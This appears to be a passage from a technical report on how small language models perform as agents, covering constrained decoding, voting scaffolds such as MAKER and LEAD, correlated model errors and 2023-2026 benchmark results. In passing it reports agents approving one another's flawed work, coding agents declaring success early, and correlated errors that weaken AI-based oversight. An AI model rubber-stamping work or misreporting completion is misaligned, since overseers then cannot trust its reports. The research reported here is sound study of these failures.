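The small model generally did better on easy and moderately difficult questions or when the expected use was light, while the larger model usually did better on hard questions or under heavy use. Snell and colleagues conclude that computation used to train a model and computation used to run it are not interchangeable one for one. A training cap would limit only the computation used in training.

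Several choices in the experiment favoured the small model. It had extra training in judging or revising answers, while the larger one gave a single answer. The researchers also sorted the questions by difficulty using 2,048 sample answers per question, and did not count that computation in the comparison. The finding about hard questions still holds, because the small model made little progress on them even with these advantages.

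*Large Language Monkeys* likewise found that the better model size depends on the task. With the same inference compute, Llama 3 8B solved more maths problems than the 70-billion-parameter version when a perfect checker selected the answers. On CodeContests, the larger model almost always solved more problems for the same compute.

When an agent has limited time, the best model size can also depend on how quickly its tools respond. In *Timely Machine* (2026), models of different sizes had the same amount of time to play text games. When the game responded instantly, an 8-billion-parameter model beat models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on one game because it was fast enough to take more turns. When responses were slow, all sizes took about the same number of turns, and the larger models made better use of them. Models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were the fastest but did worse than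 the larger ones however quickly the game responded.

Running an agent for longer often helps little more than making another independent attempt. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared coding agents with human experts in programming contests where a solution can always be improved. Each time the agents doubled their computation, their ratings rose by about the same amount, which is the rate that separate attempts would give. Human ratings rose faster as people learned about the problem. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* found that single long runs stop improving, on some tasks from the very start, and that continuing to run often makes the agent unstable.

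*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by NVIDIA researchers, is more optimistic. It argues that models below about 10 billion parameters are sufficient for many of the calls an agent makes, since most are narrow and repetitive, and that tools and feedback from verifiers can strengthen them further. This is plausible for extracting a date or filling in a form, where success is already common and easy to check. For open-ended reasoning, the paper recommends calling a larger model.

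### Masking invalid tokens

Repeated attempts cannot help a model that never writes a readable tool call, but software can often fix the format directly. The method is called constrained decoding. At each point in the output, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software works out which tokens the required format allows, sets the probability of the rest to zero and scales up what is left. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of *S*, each one's new probability is

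P(token) / *S*

Suppose a price must be a number. The model gives a 70% probability to a quotation mark, which would make the price text, and 20% and 10% to the digits 4 and 5. Masking rules out the quotation mark and rescales the digits' probabilities to 67% and 33%. The required format can be a general grammar or a particular tool's schema, which lists the tool's arguments and their types.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt and writing tool calls. The content score measures whether the values, functions and arguments are right, though for tool calls it checks only that the required arguments are present.

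| Model | Valid output, free | Valid output, masked | Content score, free | Content score, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 93% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79% | 100% | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 100% | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 93% | 100% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 1-billion-parameter Llama with masking did far better than the 3-billion-parameter version without it, though masking helped the larger model just as much. There were only 14 tasks, so one more valid output raises the rate by about seven percentage points.

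Masking did not fix misunderstandings. One task required a web search and then an email. Qwen3 0.6B called only the search tool, with or without masking, because the schema also allowed a single call. The 1-billion-parameter Llama made both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email was an empty numbered list. A stricter schema could have required two calls, but then the designer would have done that part of the planning.

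### The wrong call in a valid format

Choosing a tool includes recognising when none is suitable. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each of the 400 requests came with ten possible tools. One tool was correct for half of the requests, and "None" was correct for the other half. The mask allowed only the ten names and "None", so the model could still decline.

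With English requests, masking raised the smallest model's rate of choosing the right tool from 16.5% with unmasked one-line answers to 43.0%. But the rate at which it correctly declined to call a tool fell from 59.0% to 35.5%. The average of the two rates barely changed, so masking mostly replaced one kind of error with another. That may be a bad trade for an agent, since an unnecessary call can have real effects.

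Masking clearly reduced correct refusals, compared with completely free answers, in four of six combinations of model size and language. The largest drop was 29.5 points. The damage was greatest when the model had given more than about half of its probability to tokens that the mask removed. Masking also turned 698 failed refusals into correct ones, but 545 of the original outputs had contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that masking restored the form of the answer without improving the model's judgement.

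A badly designed mask can stop an agent from acting. In a study Lee describes, a forced JSON format prevented open models from calling any tools because it blocked the bracket that opens their usual tool-call marker.

### Effects on reasoning

Forced formats can also interfere with reasoning. A small model may need to write down intermediate results before it answers. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid schema pushes this work into fields designed for other software, or leaves no room for it. The model then gives a wrong answer in a valid format. Lee cites tests by Ray on models below 3 billion parameters in which the share of valid outputs rose to 100% while accuracy fell.

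*Constrained Decoding* (2026) disputes that masking causes the loss of accuracy. When masked and free output had the same prompt and expected format, masked output was at least as accurate, with gains of up to 17.4%. Earlier measurements that Lee cites are largely consistent with this. Asking for JSON lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by only about 1.6 points more. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from requiring the format, and a scaffold can reduce that harm by letting the model reason freely before it writes the final call.

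How much masking slows a model depends on the software. One of Chavan's two programs slowed most models by less than 4%. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), masking made small models 3.6 to 8.2 times slower on grade-school maths, and an optimised prompt produced more answers that were both correct and usable.

These experiments mostly tested single answers, so the benefit across a complete agent run is less certain. It could be large where format errors end the run, as they usually did when very small Qwen models ran in mini-SWE-agent. Wang and Huang suggest constrained decoding as a remedy for such errors but did not test it. The 0.5B model tended to announce an action instead of calling the tool, which Gumaan attributes to the model's limited ability. A mask that allowed only tool calls would prevent this, but the model would still have to choose the right meeting to cancel.

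## The million-step Towers of Hanoi and teams of weak models

Retrying a step until it succeeds requires a verifier, and many steps in an agent's work have none. A scaffold can instead ask a model the same question several times and keep the most common answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this kind of voting to every move of a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made no mistakes, even though it ran on GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. That model got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so it had practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row by itself.

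Meyerson and colleagues present the method as an alternative to building ever more capable models. If it worked on ordinary agent tasks, capping training compute would do little to limit what agents can do. But the Towers of Hanoi puzzle meets several conditions that ordinary tasks usually don't.

### One move per call

The Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. Language models that write out the whole solution themselves usually succeed with up to five or six disks and almost always fail with more.

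MAKER handles each move separately:

1. The scaffold gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The model replies with one move and the position that results from it.
2. The scaffold discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format.
3. It collects replies until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. In the full run, *k* was 3.
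4. It accepts that answer and starts a fresh call with the new position.

Each call shows the model only the latest move, so old mistakes cannot accumulate in its context and cause new ones the way they did in the running-sum experiment. In tests of single moves, the error rate stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew.

Discarding bad replies also helped. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. In one very long reply, the model overlooked that a disk was covered, found three legal moves instead of one, and kept repeating the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Bad formatting was often a sign of similar confusion, so MAKER asks again instead of repairing the reply. Constrained decoding would remove this warning sign, because it forces every reply into the correct format.

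### The chance of success and the cost

Let *p* be the chance that a single reply is correct. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies give the same answer, so that two answers race for a lead of *k* votes. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins has a mirror image that the wrong answer wins, and their probabilities are always in the ratio *p*^*k* to (1 − *p*)^*k*. The right answer therefore wins with probability

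*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* at 90% and *k* at 3, this is 99.86%. A task of *s* steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every vote:

P(success) = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

On average, each vote adds *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, to the right answer's lead, so a step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) replies when the right answer nearly always wins. The table shows the results of these formulas for the 20-disk puzzle, with a target of a 90% chance of completing it without an error.

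| Chance that one reply is correct | Lead needed (*k*) | Replies per move | Replies in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4 | 4 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 10 million |
| 60% | 40 | 200 | 210 million |
| 51% | 403 | 20,000 | 21 billion |
| 50% or less | none is enough | – | – |

Longer tasks need few extra votes. If the puzzle had twice as many moves, a model that is right 60% of the time would need a lead of 42 votes instead of 40.

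In this worst case, voting can't rescue a model that is right 50% of the time or less, because no number of votes makes the right answer likely to win the vote at every step. Just above 50%, voting would work but would take too many votes to be practical. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, whereas retries with a perfect verifier eventually succeed at any success rate above zero.

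The right answer can win with much less than half the votes if the wrong replies differ from one another. But if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, collecting more votes makes failure more certain. The right answer therefore has to be more common than any single wrong answer on every step, not just on average.

MAKER requests only one move per call because two replies that each contain a thousand moves would seldom match exactly. The scaffold would have to collect a huge number of such replies before any answer gained a lead. According to the formulas, at 99% accuracy per move, requesting a thousand moves per call would cost about 17,000 times as much as requesting one.

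OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors per move among the commercial models that Meyerson and colleagues compared, but GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole million-step puzzle. The open model gpt-oss-20B, with 20 billion parameters, would have been cheaper still, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable over millions of calls.

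### What the researchers supplied

The prompt contained a complete strategy with two rules. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. The model only had to choose the right rule, apply it and write down the new position. Meyerson and colleagues say that models often suggest this strategy themselves, but the experiment did not require them to.

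The researchers also divided the task into steps of the same kind and about equal difficulty. Each prompt showed the full state of the puzzle, so the model never had to look for missing information. The scaffold included a partial verifier, which rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle without a language model. They chose it to test whether a system can carry out a very long plan without error. They did not test the ability to find a plan, which they call "insight", in the main experiment.

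Voting also requires errors to be nearly independent. To check this, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move went wrong both times. Most of the errors therefore did not come from moves the model always gets wrong. The test cannot rule out a few such moves, because at 95% confidence up to about 3 in 10,000 could still go wrong twice, which would be about 300 moves in the full puzzle.

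The full run contained some shared errors. When the scaffold allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than would be expected if their errors were independent. Discarding suspicious replies removed some of these cases.

The worst case was move 10,241, which took 18 votes to settle on the right answer. The prompt lists each peg's disks from bottom to top. In sample wrong replies, the model mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. But it recorded the resulting position in two ways, and because MAKER counts only exact matches, this split the wrong votes between two answers.

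### Who divides the task

Few tasks come with a plan that divides them into a million easy steps. A programmer fixing a bug, for example, does not know which steps the fix needs before finding the fault. Meyerson and colleagues say the main open question about their method is whether other tasks can be divided this way. Some important problems may have no suitable division, or finding one may take too much computation.

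An early version of MAKER divides tasks itself. Some calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, and other calls vote on the proposals. The scaffold repeats this process on each part down to a fixed depth. Further calls solve the smallest parts, and the system combines and votes on the results. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers correctly every time and pairs of six-digit numbers about 95% of the time, much better than it did without the system.

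Multiplication is an easy case, however, because schoolbooks explain how to divide it into smaller steps. Two good plans for a less familiar task will rarely match word for word, so the scaffold can't choose between them by counting identical answers. A model has to judge which plan is better, and a model that can't write a good plan may not recognise one either.

In the late 2010s, the non-profit research organisation Ought studied the same question in people. It looked at whether people who each see only a fragment of a problem can solve it together, an idea it called factored cognition. In one kind of trial, programmers took short turns on the same problem, with only the code and notes that earlier participants had left. Failures are easier to interpret with people, because if skilled programmers can't solve a problem this way that any of them could solve alone, the division of the work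 must be at fault. Ought's trials were exploratory and did not settle which tasks can be divided like this. They raise the possibility that some tasks can't be done unless a single worker can see enough of the problem, however many workers there are.

### Hard steps that voting cannot fix

Even with a plan, voting can fail on a much shorter puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used Checkers Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers face each other on a row of 2*n* + 1 cells. The player must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the MAKER experiment, the prompt contained a strategy and the model made one move per call. The table gives the share of puzzles that OpenAI's o4-mini solved.

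| Checkers on each side | Moves | One call per move | With voting, lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting failed on Checkers Jumping because the errors were concentrated on a few moves. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. On Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero on most moves but above 50% on a few when each side had 12 or more checkers. On the hardest moves, the model usually chose the right move but left out a checker when it rewrote a long row of identical ones. The wrong replies often matched, so voting selected the wrong answer.

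Puzzle length mattered less than these hard moves. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20% of the puzzles with 13 checkers on each side and 100% of the longer puzzles with 14.

Pushkin and Abbé describe this as a "no-recovery bottleneck". Each call receives only the current position, so after an error the model continues from a wrong position with no record of the right one.

The LEAD method first collects several answers for the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, it asks for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts an accepted move, then votes on the next move using the rest. Starting earlier can make a hard move easier. With 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it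 started two moves earlier.

LEAD used almost five times as many tokens as ordinary voting on the 13-checker puzzle. It also never undoes a move it has accepted, so it prevents some errors but doesn't recover from them. If all the first answers are wrong in the same way, it accepts the mistake. With 17 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 gave identical wrong answers so often that the researchers increased the number of first answers from 17 to 70 to make a disagreement more likely.

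A different scaffold could get a model past these hard moves. MAKER's rule against missing disks, adapted to count checkers, would reject a board with one missing, although Pushkin and Abbé did not test this. They suggest giving every checker its own number, like the disks in the Towers of Hanoi, so that the model doesn't have to copy long rows of identical symbols. And since the model usually chose the right move, a scaffold could update the board with ordinary code, but the experiment forbade tools.

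### What a vote is worth when models err alike

Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly struggled with different moves, which suggests that a mixed group might vote better than copies of one model. Larger studies on other tasks are less encouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

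Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Weaker models may therefore make somewhat more varied errors, although their lower accuracy makes their votes less reliable.

A standard formula estimates how much information such a group provides. If *n* voters' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their votes are as consistent as those of

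*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent voters. This can never exceed 1/*ρ*. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about ten. For repeated answers from one model, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97, so even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than two independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine different models, used to judge other models' answers, provided about 2.2 independent votes. The group did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

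A majority vote can do worse than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect verifier could have picked many more correct answers than the vote did. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

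MAKER still worked with repeated answers from one model because voting can succeed even when answers are highly correlated. Answers can be correlated simply because some questions are harder than others. *Odds Law* proves that as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of drawing a question that each voter is more likely to get wrong than right. If there are no such questions, enough votes will find the right answer, even if some questions are much harder than others.

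This explains the difference between the two puzzles. On the Towers of Hanoi, the right answer was the most common one on every move, even move 10,241. On Checkers Jumping, a wrong answer was the most common on a few moves, and one such move is enough to spoil the solution. Needing the right answer to lead on every step is a very strict requirement for long tasks. If each step had a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong answer leading, a task as long as the 20-disk puzzle would have only about a 35% chance of avoiding such a step.

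### Teams on less tidy tasks

Most teams of agents divide a job into larger parts, exchange messages and combine the results, rather than voting on tiny identical steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared such teams with single agents on six benchmarks. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools and total number of rounds.

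The experiments covered four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and the scaffold joined their outputs together. In another, a coordinator directed the work. In the third, the agents debated, and the fourth had both a coordinator and debate. The table gives average success rates across the models.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
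| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average relative change was −0.3%. Teams did well on financial analysis because it divides into parts that agents can work on at the same time. One agent can read the news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Making an item in Minecraft is sequential, since each action changes what the next one can use. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the item. In a team, separate agents researched the recipe, checked the inventory and made the item, although only the last agent's work was necessary. The extra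 messages used up part of the team's budget.

The researchers estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This would make teams most useful for weaker agents, but the threshold is rough. A debating team beat a single agent that succeeded on 63% of office tasks, while a team with a coordinator did worse than a single agent that succeeded on only 34% of command-line tasks. The statistical model behind the estimate explains about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. More capable models also did better in every arrangement, including teams.

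Kim, Gu and colleagues report that agents working separately "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by poor coordination, not the number of wrong results. On average, single agents failed on 53% of tasks and separate agents on 63%, which is about 1.2 times as often. The scaffold also joined the separate agents' outputs without comparing them, so the agents did not vote and the result is not evidence against MAKER's method.

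### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,642 records of runs by seven open-source multi-agent systems, mostly using models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. Six people studied 150 of the records and sorted the failures into 14 types, and a language model then labelled the full set.

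About 44% of the labelled failures involved the design of the system or its instructions, 32% poor coordination between agents, and 24% missing or faulty checks. The most common types were repeating a step (15.7%), taking actions that did not match the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), and failing to recognise that a task was complete (12.4%). Single agents had already failed in much the same ways in 2023.

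Other failures can happen only when there are at least two agents. In one run, an agent responsible for a phone app did not tell its supervisor what format the username had to take. The supervisor did not ask, and kept trying to log in with a username in the wrong format. Agents can also approve one another's bad work. ChatDev, a system that assigns agents roles in a software company, produced a chess program that broke the rules of chess. The program passed review because the reviewers had checked little beyond whether the code would compile.

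Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not solve these problems. Still using GPT-4o, they improved ChatDev's success rate by 9.4% with clearer roles and by 15.6% with a check against the original goal. These gains show that the original design wasted some of the model's ability, but not how a much stronger model would perform in it. Success rates also remained low after the changes. The types of failure also depend on how a team is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in each system Cemri and colleagues studied shared a coordinator and a workspace, and that agents with separate private information can fail in other ways.

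Working in a team can add demands that a weak model cannot meet. In AgentVerse, for example, a model must first recruit a set number of agents and describe them in a particular format. *MASLab* (2025) tested AgentVerse with Qwen2.5-14B on science, maths and general-knowledge questions, which a model can attempt alone. Format errors caused between 22% and 57% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. This case was chosen because its results were unusually poor, but the paper reports similar problems in other team designs. Constrained decoding could prevent many of these errors.

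## Working agents in ever smaller models, 2023 to 2026

Voting, retries and teams leave the base model unchanged, but developers can also train a small model to be a better agent. By 2026, several companies had done so with models that run on a single desktop computer. In June 2023, the open model Vicuna could not write its replies in the format that the AutoGPT loop required. In April 2026, Alibaba reported that a model with 3 billion active parameters solved 73.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Most of the figures from between those dates come from the companies that made the models, and the scaffolds differ, so the direction of the trend is much clearer than its size.

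### Coding models by size and date

A model can be small in total parameters, which determine how much memory it needs, or in active parameters, which determine roughly how much computation it does for each token. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the two numbers are equal.

SWE-Gym-32B, which was trained on recordings of agents repairing software, solved about a fifth of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. In 2025 Essential AI reported nearly the same score for Rnj-1, a dense model a quarter of the size. Qwen3 8B, without written reasoning, scored only 4.5% in Essential AI's tests, according to The Decoder's *Transformer co-creator Vaswani unveils high-performance Rnj-1 coding model*. Alibaba then trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on 800,000 tasks whose results software could check. It reported a score above 70%, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next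 delivers solid coding performance in a compact package*. The figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B comes from a comparison published by Alibaba Cloud.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym-32B | 2024 | 32B | 32B | OpenHands | 20.6% | *Satori-SWE* |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 8B | 8B | – | 4.5% | Essential AI |
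| Rnj-1 | 2025 | 8B | 8B | – | 20.8% | Essential AI (maker) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | February 2026 | 80B | 3B | SWE-agent | above 70% | Alibaba (maker) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 35B | 3B | Alibaba's own | 73.4% | Alibaba (maker) |

The last two scores are close to the 69.0% that Vals AI measured for GPT-5 in mini-SWE-agent, though the scaffolds differ. Alibaba Cloud reports a slightly higher score for Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model of the same generation: 77.2%, compared with 76.2% for the company's earlier 397B-A17B model. The newer model needs about a fifteenth of the memory, but it does more computation per token because all 27 billion of its parameters are active.

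The companies got these gains in different ways. Essential AI says it concentrated on better pretraining and did comparatively little reinforcement learning, while Alibaba emphasises practice on agent tasks. Better pretraining can evidently also make a small model a better agent, although Essential AI's 8-billion-parameter model scored far below the levels reached in 2026.

### Harder benchmarks and newer models

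Because SWE-bench Verified has faulty tests and leaked answers, later releases mostly report other benchmarks. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, is the most useful of these for comparing small models because its scores are widely spread. Poolside (2026), which builds coding models, published results for two of its Laguna models, and Qwen, Alibaba's model team, did so for two generations of its 27-billion-parameter model. The Russian article *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) reports the highest DeepSWE score in the table, which Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI employees, claims for Inkling 2 Mini.

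| Model | Release | Total / active parameters | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna M.1 | April 2026 | 225B / 23B | 44.9% | 49.2% | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | April 2026 | 27B / 27B | 63.4% | 53.5% | 13.3% |
| Laguna S 2.1 | July 2026 | 118B / 8B | 70.2% | 59.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 27B / 27B | 73.0% | 61.7% | 42.2% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 2026 | 26.4B / 3.4B | – | – | 48.2% |

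Laguna S 2.1 has about half as many parameters as Laguna M.1 and a third as many active ones, yet it scored 25 points higher on Terminal-Bench three months later. The two Qwen models can be compared more directly, since they are the same size and Qwen tested both with the same scaffolds. According to Qwen's release notes, they came out less than four months apart, on 22 April and 14 August. The newer model gained 8 points on SWE-bench Pro and 10 on Terminal-Bench, but its score on DeepSWE tripled.

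Compounding doesn't fully explain that jump. If success on a task is *p*^*t*, a better *p* multiplies the logarithm of the success rate by the same factor on every benchmark, regardless of task length. The gain on SWE-bench Pro implies a factor of 0.77, and the gain on Terminal-Bench implies 0.69. These factors would have raised the DeepSWE score from 13.3% to between 21% and 25%, but it rose to 42.2%. The calculation is rough because it treats all the tasks in a benchmark as alike. The rest of the gain could come from better recovery from errors, which *p*^*t* ignores, or from Alibaba having started to train for this kind of task.

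DeepSWE also produces some odd rankings. In Poolside's comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 49 billion active, scored 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro and 9.0% on DeepSWE. Laguna S 2.1 scored four points higher on SWE-bench Pro, but its DeepSWE score was more than four times as high. A difference that large probably reflects training or scaffolds as well as ability.

Inkling 2 Mini shows that even active parameters can be a misleading measure of size. It has 24 layers in four blocks of six, and each token passes through the two middle blocks three times. The extra passes add computation without adding weights to store, so the model uses about as much computation per token as one with 5.4 billion active parameters. In a research version, going from one pass to three increased the length of tasks the model could do without written reasoning from 16 seconds to 37. The company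 also shrank the model by pruning. According to IT之家's *TML 发布循环 Transformer 模型 Inkling 2 Mini，多项表现在 100B 以内领先*, the company kept only the 128 most used of the 384 experts originally in each layer. Experts are the sub-networks from which a mixture-of-experts model picks a few for each token.

### Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 at similar sizes

Alibaba's April 2026 comparison includes two models from Google's Gemma 4 family. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has more active parameters than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but fewer total parameters.

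| Test | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Gemma 4 31B (dense) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 17.4% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 13.8% | 35.7% | 49.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 34.2% | 42.9% | 51.5% |
| TAU3-Bench (customer service) | 59.0% | 67.5% | 67.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (single programs) | 77.1% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 82.3% | 84.3% | 86.0% |

The two mixture-of-experts models score within four points of each other on science questions and on writing single programs, but Qwen scores four times as high on repairing software over many steps. Scores on tests of knowledge or one-shot programming would hardly have predicted this gap. Size cannot explain it either, unless a difference of 9 billion total parameters matters far more for bug repair than for other tasks.

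Alibaba may have trained its model much more on this kind of work, or the scaffold may have suited Qwen. Alibaba ran the SWE-bench tests in an internal scaffold with a command line and file-editing tools, but used Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold, for Terminal-Bench. The gap was 56 points on SWE-bench but 17 on Terminal-Bench. The dense Gemma model scored 52.0% in Alibaba's scaffold, so the scaffold could work with a Gemma model, but something about it may have lowered the smaller one's score.

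Alibaba's table shows a similar drop for one of its own models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which solved 70.0% of SWE-bench Verified but scored 4.4% on SkillsBench, which Alibaba ran in the OpenCode scaffold. On SkillsBench, the dense Qwen3.5-27B scored 27.2% and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 28.7%. An isolated score that low from a model that does well elsewhere is a reason to check the run records before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

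AgentFloor supports both explanations for Gemma. Gemma 4 26B was the best open model overall on AgentFloor's short tasks, but on the longest ones it often ran out of steps or called tools that did not exist. Longer bug repairs would expose that weakness more, and a scaffold that corrected invented tool names might hide some of it. Whichever explanation accounts for more of the gap, two models of similar size can be on opposite sides of the competence floor for bug repair in a given scaffold, so parameter count alone cannot determine where that floor is.

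### Poolside's claim about persistence

Poolside attributes the gains in Laguna S 2.1 to better behaviour, which it describes as "more verification, less taking things for granted, not declaring victory early", and to more persistence. In the same passage, quoted in The Decoder's *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model*, the company writes that it did "not necessarily add more intelligence". Earlier Laguna models sometimes stopped when only part of a test suite passed, or abandoned an approach two steps before it would have worked.

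A change of this kind could matter a great deal over a long task. The agent in the earlier example, which could repair its errors, survived 100 steps about 60% of the time. If persistence cut its chance of failing for good after an error from 5% to 2%, it would survive about 80% of the time, even though it would still make errors just as often.

To teach these habits, Poolside trained the model in 409,000 simulated environments, including 168,000 for software engineering and 83,000 for command-line work. The largest single source was about 38,000 real code changes from roughly 17,000 projects. The company gave the model longer runs and ran the same prompts in several scaffolds so that it would not learn the habits of only one. One new type of task required the model to install a project, set up its dependencies, and get the tests running.

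The evidence doesn't separate persistence from ability. Poolside says the improvement over its smaller XS 2.1 model came mainly from scaling up and from training after pretraining, so S 2.1 is larger as well as more persistent. The comparison with the larger M.1 rules out size as the reason, but those two models also differ in their training. Switching off written reasoning cut the DeepSWE score from 40.4% to 16.5% and the Terminal-Bench score from 70.2% to 60.4%. The drop fits Poolside's account if the model does its checking in that reasoning, but it would also fit a model that had become better at thinking problems through.

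Poolside also describes impressive single runs. In one, Laguna built a working browser engine from an empty folder in 50 minutes. In another, it solved Erdős Problem 397, a math problem open since 1975, in 40 steps for 9 cents. GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved the problem in January 2026, but Laguna's training data ended in November 2025, so Poolside calls the proof an independent rediscovery. These hand-picked examples show the model at its best. The benchmark runs are a better test of the claim, and Poolside has published the full record of every one. Anyone could count how often Laguna gives up early or stops without checking, and compare it with other models in the same scaffold.

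If Poolside is right, some small models that fail as agents already have the skills they need and lack only the habits to use them. This would resemble the AgentFloor case in which Ministral 3 8B made all the right calls on the purchasing task but never submitted the result. Training can fix such a failure without making the model larger, but it would help much less with a model that can't do one of the steps at all.

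### Small models that operate a computer

Earlier agents were particularly weak at operating a computer through its screen, as METR's much shorter time horizons for such tasks showed. OSWorld-Verified tests this ability on everyday tasks in desktop programs, and AndroidWorld tests it on phones. In 2026, Qwen's scores on both rose quickly without any increase in model size.

| Model | Parameters | OSWorld-Verified | AndroidWorld |
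|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 63.9% | 70.3% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B (Meta) | 30B | 65.9% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 84.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not published | 72.7% | 62.0% |

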